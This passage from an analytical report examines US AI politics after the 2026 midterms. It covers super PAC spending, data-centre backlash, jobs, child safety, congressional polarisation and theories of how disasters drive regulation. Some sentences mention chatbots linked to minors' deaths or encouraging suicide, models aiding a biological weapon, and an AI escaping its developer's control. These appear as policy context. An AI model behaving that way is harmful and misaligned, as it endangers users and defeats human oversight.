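The networks have also backed many winners. According to a tally on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had backed by the summer had won their primaries, two had yet to face theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat, had lost. Public First's candidates had all won except Bores. But a group can raise its success rate by giving to candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI groups modelled themselves. Fairshake won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI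 industry was similarly cautious in its direct donations. According to Citation Needed's *Elections*, AI companies and executives gave $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader.

Voters often had no way of knowing that AI was at issue, because the television and digital ads from the two big networks largely avoided it, according to Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. The losses therefore show that money from AI donors was not enough to save Republicans in a very bad year, but not whether voters would reject a candidate for opposing guardrails. The choice of ads is better evidence, because people with tens of millions of dollars to spend, and every reason to test their messages, evidently thought that defending AI would not win votes.

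One ad that did defend AI may matter more for the coalition than its budget suggests. White describes how the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future used it in Kansas to promote the technology and warn that politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit. This is a plain party cue to Republicans that regulation belongs to the left. The Republican it supported, Roger Marshall, lost.

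### Four million dollars against four Republicans

Democrats tried the opposite cue on 29 October, five days before the election, when a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of advertising against four House Republicans in swing districts: Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett of Michigan. All four had voted in May 2025 for the budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

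The campaign group had commissioned polls in the four districts. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reports that voters there trusted Democrats more than Republicans, by seven to ten points, to hold AI executives accountable, and that they worried more about preemption (the blocking of state laws) than about data centres. The second result would be important if it held up, because it would mean that voters care about guardrails themselves and not only about data centres. But the group released the polls to promote its ads, and few voters had probably thought about preemption before an interviewer described it.

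The ads' effect is unknown. They ran for only a few days, after many people had voted early, and in a very good year for Democrats, so even four defeats would not show that AI had caused them. To measure the effect, the group would have had to run the ads only in randomly chosen places, then compare the swing there with the swing elsewhere.

In a rougher comparison, which Reason cites, Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Operatives from both parties had said before the election that the message was performing poorly. Reason suggests that Republicans had also shifted their position on data centres, which left Democrats with less to attack. Democrats in harder districts may also have been more willing to try a new issue, in which case they would have done worse whatever they advertised.

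Republicans had shifted on data centres. Rogers called for a one-year moratorium on new ones in Michigan, and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make data centres pay for the utilities they use, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). Both candidates lost, but their shift shows that an issue that doesn't decide an election can still change candidates' behaviour if they fear it might.

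### Power bills and land

People have acted most on their complaints about data centres. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of land. Some of the hostility is towards AI or technology companies in general. Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, heard people in focus groups call the buildings "soulless", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When he explained that data centres run services such as Netflix, they replied that those services already worked fine.

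Opposition to data centres crosses party lines among voters, but Democrats have benefited more from it. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in the webinar Mills covered that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places that passed restrictions. Yet CBS News found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, and Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). An exit poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Trump helped them by writing that communities which oppose data centres "want to be backwards and poor". Hawley, by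 contrast, endorsed a national moratorium a week after the vote.

The laws are mostly local, and some are strict. In November, voters approved five complete bans on data centres, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, also in Ohio, requires developers of the largest data centres to provide financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. None of these measures is a guardrail on AI itself, because a company can obey them all and still release an untested model that it trained in another county.

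### Jobs

Fear of losing jobs to AI is widespread, but there is no obvious law to address it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, met young union members who worried about careers they had just begun. Persily heard the same worry from Stanford students who were skilled programmers. James Talarico in Texas and Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, both Democrats who won Senate seats, made jobs central to what they said about AI.

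Republicans are less likely than Democrats to share the worry (the gap was 16 points in Annenberg's summer survey), but populists on the right have taken it up. In November 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, proposed a law requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. It would produce information but would not save any jobs. As Mamo pointed out, rules on layoffs are also hard to apply because it is difficult to establish that automation caused a job loss, and an employer who had to pay for admitting it would give another reason. He conceded that policymakers do not yet have "a robust policy response".

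The existing laws deal with unfair uses of AI rather than job losses. An Illinois statute of 2024, for example, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate when they hire, promote or dismiss people, but it doesn't stop them from replacing workers with cheaper AI.

### Harm to children

Child safety has changed fewer votes than data centres, but it has the strongest claim to be a bipartisan issue. Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors, including Megan Garcia's over her son. The parents could describe a particular child, a particular product and a company that might have acted differently, whereas complaints about lost jobs and power bills are rarely so specific.

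Ken Paxton, the Republican whom Talarico beat in Texas, campaigned on restricting AI bots' contact with minors, according to ABC News, though he took no position on the wider risks from the leading AI companies. Democrats had also acted in California, where SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. This law is a guardrail in the full sense, unlike a data-centre ban, but it covers only one kind of product and one kind of harm.

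### Can these complaints hold the coalition together?

Everyday complaints about AI may be able to sustain support for guardrails without a disaster because their causes recur. Power bills arrive every month, and layoffs and lawsuits continue, so politicians keep hearing about AI. These complaints can also protect laws that have little to do with them. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws on both chatbots and catastrophic risk, and parents and governors preserved both kinds of law when they helped defeat it. El-Sayed's campaign combined everyday concerns about jobs and affordability with proposals for a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. The AI researcher David Krueger argues, in a commentary on Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* page, that voters really want a pause on AI itself, but the ballot measures can't confirm this because none of them included that question.

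The counterargument is that people who are angry about a power bill will want a law about power bills. Legislatures have limited time, and a politician who has passed a data-centre moratorium can tell voters that he has dealt with AI. Persily made the related point that existing liability law could handle some specific harms but would be inadequate for a risk to humanity's existence, because nobody could collect damages after such a catastrophe. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, understood why legislators would start with children, but he opposed going one issue at a time because he thought AI was moving too fast. He wanted product liability and an agency able to evaluate AI systems before release.

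A law that required developers to test models before release and report incidents afterwards could reveal both that a chatbot encourages suicide and that it helps with a biological weapon, depending on what it required them to test for. A law written only for companion apps might not cover the large models that companies use for programming or research.

The greater danger to the coalition is that its opponents can settle the popular complaints separately. Cruz tried this in June 2025, when he offered Blackburn an exemption for child-safety laws in return for a moratorium on other state AI laws. That December, Trump's order told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, except those on child safety and data-centre infrastructure. These two complaints have the clearest support across party lines. Parents and homeowners could accept such a deal without giving up anything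 they had campaigned for, but state laws on catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53, would then lose many of their defenders.

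## Why do members of Congress divide over AI more than their voters do?

A deal that traded child-safety rules for preemption would have to pass Congress, where the parties are further apart on AI than their voters are. Majorities of both parties' voters say the government has done too little to regulate AI. But among members of Congress with a public record on AI, most Republicans are enthusiastic about it and most Democrats are critical. Members have to take positions on particular bills, which involve costs, enforcers and lobbyists that poll questions leave out. They also have more reason than voters to follow a president of their own party and to deny the other party a success.

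### Sorting 256 members

In June 2026, Anusha Mathur of the Washington news site NOTUS judged whether 256 of the 535 members of Congress were generally positive, generally critical or mixed on AI, based on their public statements and the bills they had proposed.

| | Republicans (118) | Democrats (134) |
|---|---|---|
| Generally positive | nearly 70% | under 15% |
| Generally critical | under 15% | nearly 60% |

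She also lists three independents, which brings the total to 255, one short of her own figure.

In Congress, the share of critics differs by more than 40 points between the parties. Among voters, the gap was 22 points when Annenberg asked in the summer whether the government had done too little. But these figures measure different things. Mathur usually counted members as critical if they had sponsored a bill with AI safeguards, and as positive if they had called for deregulation to advance AI, such as faster permits for AI infrastructure. A member could want both faster permits and mandatory safety tests. None of the Republicans she talked to said there should be no regulation at all.

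The count also leaves out more than half of Congress. Members with strong views are more likely to have said something she could classify, so the count probably makes the parties look further apart than they are. Nearly 70% of the 118 Republicans she counted is about 80 people, out of roughly 270 Republicans in the two chambers.

Mathur emailed the members to ask whether they agreed with her label. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Anxious Democratic staff called and wrote to say that "critical" was too simple, and she ended up with a dozen fewer Democrats in that group. Without those changes, about 68% of Democrats would have been critical, almost a mirror image of the Republicans. Dave Min of California, one of the Democrats who moved, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" but praised AI's "tremendous innovation" in his reply to her. Only one Republican office asked for a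 change, saying its boss was very positive rather than mixed.

Because members could correct their labels, the count partly measures how they want to be seen. Republicans seem comfortable being seen as the party of AI, while many Democrats don't want to be the party against it, perhaps because of the AI industry's campaign money or because they share the worry about China.

The division is recent. In 2024, House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI, which agreed on 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that much of this cooperation later "ground to a halt", and he blamed Trump's hands-off approach. Democrats have a partisan reason to blame Trump, and research on state legislatures suggests that cooperation on AI was fragile before he returned to office.

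### Four triggers

Polarisation is the sorting of opinion on an issue so that a person's party predicts their position. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied how it began in state AI policy between 2019 and 2022. They looked for four triggers:

- Problem definition: what legislators think is wrong. A secret algorithm is a newer complaint than racial discrimination, on which the parties already have positions.
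- Policy tools: what the law would do. A duty to notify people asks less of business than a ban or a new regulator.
- Stakeholders: who turns up to support or oppose the bill.
- Policy area: the field to which the bill belongs, such as policing, insurance or schools, each with its own lobbies and old quarrels.

Because AI touches so many fields, its advocates can often choose the one where they expect the least resistance. The three political scientists call this "subsystem shopping".

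They first emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. The table gives the percentage who held each view.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 |
| Would support a privacy law | 70 | 61 |
| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 67 | 38 |
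| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53 | 48 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51 | 18 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 |

About 43 of the respondents were Democrats and 84 were Republicans. With groups that small, a gap between the parties has a margin of error of about 18 points. The gaps on formal regulation, policing and weapons are hard to attribute to chance. Where the survey found only a small gap, it could have missed a real difference of 15 points. Legislators who answer an email about AI may also be unusually interested in it, and these legislators answered before ChatGPT existed.

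Still, the pattern is plausible. Legislators of both parties worried about AI but disagreed about whether the government should respond with formal rules. A larger survey, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern among about 500 elected county, city and township officials questioned in 2022 and again in 2023. Republicans and Democrats expected similar effects from AI on most questions, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of policies to deal with them.

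### Two Colorado laws

Jacobson and her colleagues also traced four sets of AI rules through state legislatures. Two came from Colorado, where Democrats controlled the legislature. In 2021 the legislature passed a law on how insurers use AI to set prices, and every Republican opposed it. A year later it passed a law on facial recognition with support from both parties, including some of the loudest opponents of the insurance law.

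| Trigger | Insurance pricing, 2021 | Facial recognition, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | discrimination against protected groups, especially by race | several problems, of which racial bias was one |
| Tool | insurers test their own systems and report the results | a pause on purchases by police and public schools, interim rules and a working group |
| Stakeholders | insurers and chambers of commerce against civil-rights and consumer groups | six academics in favour; two industry witnesses against |
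| Policy area | insurance and consumer protection | policing combined with schools |

In 2021, legislators facing the problem fell into an existing argument about whether racial bias in insurance was real and whether the market or the government should correct it. The witnesses matched the parties' usual allies, so a Republican legislator could have guessed his party's position from the witness list. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or wanted drastic changes, while twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it. No academics testified.

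In 2022 that was harder. The two opponents came from a security trade association and Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that was founded in 2017 and had little lobbying experience. The companies' customers did not unite behind them, and an association of police chiefs even favoured a pause on new purchases. Adding schools to the bill also made the debate less like an ordinary fight over crime.

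However, the law with the milder tool was more divisive. The insurance law only required companies to test and report, with no enforcement, yet it divided the parties completely. The facial-recognition law stopped purchases and still won Republican votes. The strength of the tool evidently does not determine whether the parties agree. The two laws differed in all four respects, so comparing them cannot show which trigger mattered most.

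The other cases suggest that tools sometimes matter. In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. In 2021, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity. An Idaho bill dealt with software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Its sponsor dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias, and the legislature then unanimously passed what was left, a rule opening the software to public inspection. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped draft it.

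Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreements on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a notice rule because it implicitly approves the use of AI, and Democrats because they see it as a first step. Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so their cases cannot show how often bills fail for partisan reasons.

In Congress, conditions now look more like Colorado's in 2021 than in 2022. AI developers have lobbyists and super PACs, and the 2026 Senate draft included a federal power to block unsafe models, a much stronger tool than a notice. Republicans have also framed AI in terms of issues familiar to them. Andy Barr of Kentucky told Mathur that AI was a matter of economic competitiveness, national security and China. Guardrails against catastrophic risk have one advantage, because a model escaping its developer's control is a new problem on which neither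 party has an established position.

Voters encounter few of these triggers, because a poll question about safety tests doesn't mention the agency that would check the results or the witnesses who oppose the idea. This difference probably explains some of the gap between Congress and the public.

### Following a party, owning an issue

Voters and politicians both save effort by following cues from their party's leaders. In an experiment published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge invented welfare policies. A generous one paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, and a strict one paid $250. When Cohen named no party, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. When he told students which party supported a policy, they followed their own party almost regardless of the amount, and denied that the party's position had influenced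 them.

In real politics, leaders of the same party often disagree. In experiments published in 2011, the political scientist John Bullock also found that when people had some information about a policy, it affected their views at least as much as party cues did. Most voters know little about AI bills, so they should be open to cues if their leaders ever send a consistent one. Members of Congress know more, but Republican members who defy the president risk a primary challenge, which their voters don't have to worry about.

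Issue ownership gives members another reason to divide. A party owns an issue when voters trust it more than the other party to handle it, as they have often trusted Democrats on health care and Republicans on crime. The owner wants elections to be about that issue, and the other party wants to change the subject. If Democrats came to own AI safety, a bipartisan law would give away part of their advantage, and Republicans would gain little by helping Democrats prove themselves on the issue.

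So far, AI is not clearly any one party's issue, even in other countries. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used a language model to classify speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and April 2026, and found 5,317 that connected AI with work. Left and right raised the subject about equally often but described it differently. Among speeches with a clear view, roughly nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat to workers, while 80% to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned its opportunities.

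In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, by contrast, left-right ideology made no significant difference to whether people wanted AI regulated. Politicians may be more divided than voters in many countries, so the gap in the United States may not have purely American causes. The comparison is rough because the speeches were about jobs and the survey was about regulation in general. Politicians also choose what to stress in speeches, and their own views may be less partisan.

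### The president and the Republicans who broke with him

Trump has given the most prominent Republican cue on AI. He generally opposes strict regulation, although he ordered some additional oversight of AI companies in June 2026. Days after a senior Anthropic researcher estimated about a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade, Trump posted on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also called the dangers a hoax.

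Republicans in Congress did not all follow the president's cues on AI. More than a dozen told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". John Kennedy of Louisiana worried that AI systems could become something like an independent species. Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, said the danger was "not a hoax".

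John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, went further than most. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that he thought guardrails "make sense" for the most advanced models, though he wanted a "light touch". He and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had a bill that would require the developers of those models to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight.

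The revolt was broad for a party that rarely contradicts Trump, but it involved only a dozen or so members, about 5% of the Republicans in Congress. Tillis had already announced that he would not run again, so he had less to fear from Republican primary voters. Talking to a reporter is also less politically risky than voting against the president. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, saying the president had only dismissed predictions that everyone would be dead in ten years. Other Republicans suspected a money grab by the AI companies, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Distrust of big technology companies, which helped bring populists into the coalition, can therefore also lead Republicans to dismiss those companies' warnings.

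Republicans have resisted Trump more effectively when they could appeal to an older party principle. When he backed preemption in late 2025, governors and state attorneys general could appeal to states' rights. Everett (2025), in *AI regulation delays plague Congress*, says the measure was left out of the defence bill because Republicans were split. At least a dozen Republican offices objected when Trump proposed that the federal government take shares in the largest AI companies, according to NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea*. Hawley, the party's best-known critic of the AI industry, said he was "not a huge fan of the government owning industry".

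Mandatory safety tests have no such protection. The party's usual dislike of regulation and the president's cue both discourage Republicans from supporting them, so those who do need some other justification. Blackburn justified her support by tying it to the president. She named her bill the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act and said that it would "codify the President's agenda", according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). But the bill greatly expands on the White House's four-page framework, and S&P Global (2026) noted key differences between her plan and his.

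In Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026), Hawley tells Republicans that they can gain politically from scepticism about AI, especially among people who already find their bills too high. In a December 2025 memo obtained by NOTUS, a Republican strategist similarly warned party leaders against "tying ourselves to a historically unpopular tech industry". These arguments appeal to members who fear losing a general election. Members in safe Republican seats have more to fear from a primary, where Trump's opinion counts for more.

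### Does an issue polarise simply because time passes?

One view is that every new issue eventually polarises, so bipartisan support for guardrails will last only a few years whether or not anything goes wrong. Another is that the parties drift apart because nothing has gone badly wrong, and a disaster would bring them back together. AI's history cannot fully distinguish between these views, because years have passed without a disaster, but it does provide evidence on whether time alone is enough to divide the parties.

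Among local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues, the share of Republicans who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, while the share of Democrats rose from 75% to 84%. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, in a year when ChatGPT appeared and no AI disaster occurred. In Pew's surveys, the partisan gap in worry about AI also shrank, from 13 points in 2023 to one in 2025.

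Since then, voters' views have followed changes of power more closely than the passage of time. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024, since updated) is an open survey that asks a new group of 11 Americans every day how far they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered, and average support had fallen from 0.99 to 0.46 on a scale from −3 to +3. Support changed at different rates in the two parties, and Republicans' average first exceeded Democrats' in December 2024, between Trump's election and his inauguration. The exact month is uncertain because the survey draws on an online panel and reaches only about 330 people a month before they are divided by party. Jones suggests that people may support powerful technologies more when their own party holds power. Pew's finding that the parties swapped places on trust in government regulation fits his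 explanation.

The better evidence for the first view comes from legislatures. Illinois legislators went from agreement to the start of a split in two years, and the House went from a joint task force to Mathur's lopsided count in about 18 months. But the Illinois bill had also become tougher and shifted its focus to race, and a new president had taken office in Washington. Time gives such changes a chance to happen, as several have for AI, but doesn't make them inevitable.

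Harm doesn't guarantee agreement either. The COVID-19 pandemic killed more than a million Americans, and the parties still split over masks and vaccines. In 2013, the Senate rejected wider background checks four months after a gunman murdered 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School. A serious AI disaster could divide the parties in the same way if one blamed the technology and the other blamed the people who had used it.

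### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will take over both chambers on 3 January 2027. They could hold up to 56 Senate seats, according to a letter Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released on 19 November. With 56, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, compared with 13 in 2025. To override a veto, they would still need 11 Republicans if every senator voted, as well as two-thirds of the House.

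More power may not make Democrats more willing to compromise. In the letter, John Hickenlooper of Colorado told the candidates for Senate leader that the party had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election. He named AI safety as one of its three priorities and proposed a select committee on AI to help make Democrats the party Americans trust. Under this plan for issue ownership, Democrats would benefit from passing a law, but they might also benefit in 2028 if Trump vetoed a popular bill, and they wouldn't have to share the credit.

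Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, proposes something closer to a bargain. His plan includes a bipartisan joint committee and bipartisan bills, with mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Other Democratic plans are more combative. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists a promise by Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, to investigate Nvidia's conduct and "corrupt abuse of power" at Trump's Commerce Department. Such inquiries may be justified, but they give Republicans a reason to treat AI oversight as an attack on their president.

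Republicans will have less responsibility for what Congress does, so they can oppose Democratic bills without offering their own. But those who think they lost the majority partly because of AI may want a law to point to. Chueri and Törnberg found that parties in government talked more about AI's opportunities, and parties in opposition more about threats and regulation, even after controlling for ideology, country and year. They present this as a description, not as proof that taking office changes a party's views. The finding is also hard to apply to a divided government, in which Democrats will run Congress and Republicans the executive branch.

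If a Democrat won the presidency in 2028, Republicans would no longer have to defend an administration's record on AI. They might become more critical of the technology, as their voters were under Biden, or attack the new administration's rules. Trump's veto makes a strict federal law unlikely until January 2029. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, expected consensus to remain almost unimaginable for about that long, whichever party won Congress. The bill Thune wrote with Klobuchar could test the legislators' coalition sooner. If Democrats bring it to a vote, Republicans who called the dangers real in September will have to decide whether to support a guardrail that their own Senate leader helped write.

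## Why might support for regulation depend on visible incidents?

A bill like the one Thune wrote with Klobuchar has to compete for attention before it gets a vote, because Congress can work on only a few subjects at once. Voters and news editors have similar limits. The main theories of how governments take up a problem are therefore largely about attention and why people who have long known of a danger suddenly treat it as urgent. A disaster is the obvious trigger because voters, reporters and legislators all hear of it on the same day.

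Most voters in both parties want more AI regulation, but few base their vote on it. An incident could therefore help the coalition even if it changed nobody's mind, by drawing attention to the issue or giving legislators a reason to act this year.

### Alarm, and then the price

The economist Anthony Downs thought that public attention to social problems follows a cycle that has little to do with how bad the problems are. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divides the cycle into five stages:

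1. A harmful condition exists, and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. Dramatic events, or something else, alarm the public, who also become confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, including sacrifices by large groups that benefit from the way things are.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and by then a newer issue is usually causing alarm.
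5. The problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created during the alarm mostly survive.

A danger that has not yet caused a disaster should be in the first stage, but AI doesn't fit well there because the public is already worried about it. ChatGPT may have caused that alarm without a disaster. If so, the coalition should worry about the third stage, in which support for guardrails would weaken as people learned what the rules would require them to give up.

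Problems that go through the whole cycle tend to share three traits. They hurt a minority much more than everyone else, they come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting, or no longer are. Harm to children from chatbots has the first two traits. Catastrophic risk has no victims yet, so there is nothing to show on television. But Downs expected concern for the environment to fade more slowly than most causes, partly because the word "environment" was vague enough to unite people with different complaints. "Safety" is similarly vague in the AI debate.

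The fifth stage is encouraging for the law test, because a guardrail passed during an alarm could remain in force after the alarm fades. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was created for the War on Poverty and still existed after poverty had faded as an issue. Congress replaced that office within three years of his article and closed its successor in 1981, but some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, are still running.

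### Windows and focusing events

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon set out to explain how governments make policy when there is more than one way to think about a problem (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*). In his account, a disaster is only one of several things that can lead to a law. He described three "streams" that mostly flow separately: problems that people want the government to deal with, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds office. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Someone who has been promoting the proposal, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, then has to connect it to the problem before attention moves on. Advocates can miss a window if they are unprepared. Brookings' *From agenda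 setting to policy adoption* (2026) warns that windows can close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them.

In Kingdon's theory, a problem can become prominent through a sudden event or a change in an indicator, such as the unemployment or crime rate. The theory therefore allows for regulation of a danger before it causes a disaster, if a trusted indicator shows that the danger is growing. AI has no such indicator yet. A national count of incidents, which developers would have to report, could become one, so a modest reporting requirement might produce the evidence for stricter guardrails.

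Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to mean a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. In the conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) argues that the term should cover only crises and disasters. He calls an event potentially focusing if it is rare, does harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time.

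Reporters then cover the event, especially if it has sympathetic victims and striking pictures. Some groups present it as a policy failure and say their proposal would have prevented it. Their opponents try to slow the process until people start thinking about costs, which is Downs's third stage. Birkland looked for effects in the two years after an event, and he stresses that an event does not guarantee change.

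On this theory, a danger that has not yet caused harm remains a matter for specialists, and whoever already dominates the field can keep it that way. The condition that everyone finds out at once is hard for AI incidents to meet. Unlike an airline after a plane crash, a company that discovers its model has done something dangerous may know for weeks before anyone else, and can prepare its own account of what went wrong.

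One weakness of the theory, which Birkland admits, is that nobody can tell how focusing an event was until afterwards. But his earlier work suggests that a disaster achieves less when the politics of the issue is already polarised. In *After Disaster*, he found that this limited the effect of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, whereas the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress. If that holds for AI, a disaster would do more for guardrails while both parties still supported them.

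### Long quiet, sudden change

In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones observe that most American government policies barely change for years, and then some change drastically. In the stable periods, a field is under a "policy monopoly", in which a limited set of officials and interests makes the decisions and a favourable idea of the policy's purpose makes objectors look uninformed or irresponsible. Any strong push provokes opposition, which they call negative feedback and compare to a thermostat. The fight over preemption followed this pattern, with each attempt to block state laws drawing opposition from governors and attorneys general.

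Sudden change comes from positive feedback, in which one change makes the next more likely. People may copy one another, as donors do when they back a candidate who seems to be winning, or they may start paying attention to a side of the issue they had ignored. For example, a senator may have always thought of AI as a race with China. If a hearing on chatbots and suicide makes her give more weight to protecting children, she can vote for a guardrail without changing her mind about China.

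A crisis can force such a shift, but so can a lawsuit, an election or a determined opponent. Baumgartner and Jones give the example of the tobacco settlement, which grew out of new legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted. For a danger that has not struck, they would predict a long period of little action, possibly followed by a burst of it, with or without a disaster. The prediction is plausible but hard to test, because almost any period of inaction is consistent with it.

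The political scientist Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model of public opinion may be more useful for the voter test. He argued that the public becomes more conservative when policy gets too liberal for it, and more liberal when policy gets too conservative. If this holds for AI, people would keep asking for more regulation as long as they got little. Annenberg's question about whether the government has done too little measures this demand relative to current policy. The coalition could then last for years while Congress did nothing, and the majority that says "too little" could shrink after a law passed, even if nobody had turned against guardrails.

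### What comes easily to mind

These theories assume that vivid events affect people more than statistics do. Psychologists partly explain this with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973. In one experiment, they read people lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. When asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

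The habit usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. News coverage does this for tornadoes, while asthma deaths are rarely reported. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues, people thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

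A catastrophe without precedent should therefore seem less likely than it is. People also have many memories of harmless AI, because they use it every day and nothing terrible happens. But imagined examples can make an event seem more likely too. The psychologist John Carroll found in 1978 that people who had imagined a particular candidate winning the 1976 presidential election thought that outcome more likely. Decades of films about hostile machines may have had a similar effect on how likely an AI catastrophe seems. Availability can explain why voters can easily picture AI escaping human control, but it can't show whether they are right to fear it. It also suggests that the fear could fade if the films came to seem dated and nothing resembling them had happened.

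### A thousand votes or $405 million

Worry affects policy only if politicians gain something by responding to it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) measured what American presidents gained from relief spending, which is paid after a flood or storm, and from preparedness spending, which is paid beforehand, for example for flood control. The study compared spending, damage and presidential votes in more than 3,000 counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for the national mood in each election.

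When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

Healy and Malhotra put the price of one extra vote at about $27,000 in relief. Suppose a president has $27 million to spend:

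- As relief, it brings about $27 million ÷ $27,000 = 1,000 votes.
- As preparedness, it brings no votes but prevents about $27 million × 15 = $405 million of damage.

Each vote a president gains by choosing disaster relief over preparedness costs the country about $405,000 in avoidable damage. This figure is an average, and if the government funds the most urgent projects first, each additional dollar of preparedness will prevent less damage. But the gap is so large that presidents would still have an incentive to favor relief even if the average greatly overstates what additional preparedness would prevent. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

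Counties that had suffered more damage received more relief, but not significantly more preparedness. A disaster may therefore not produce guardrails, since politicians can also respond by compensating the victims without addressing the cause.

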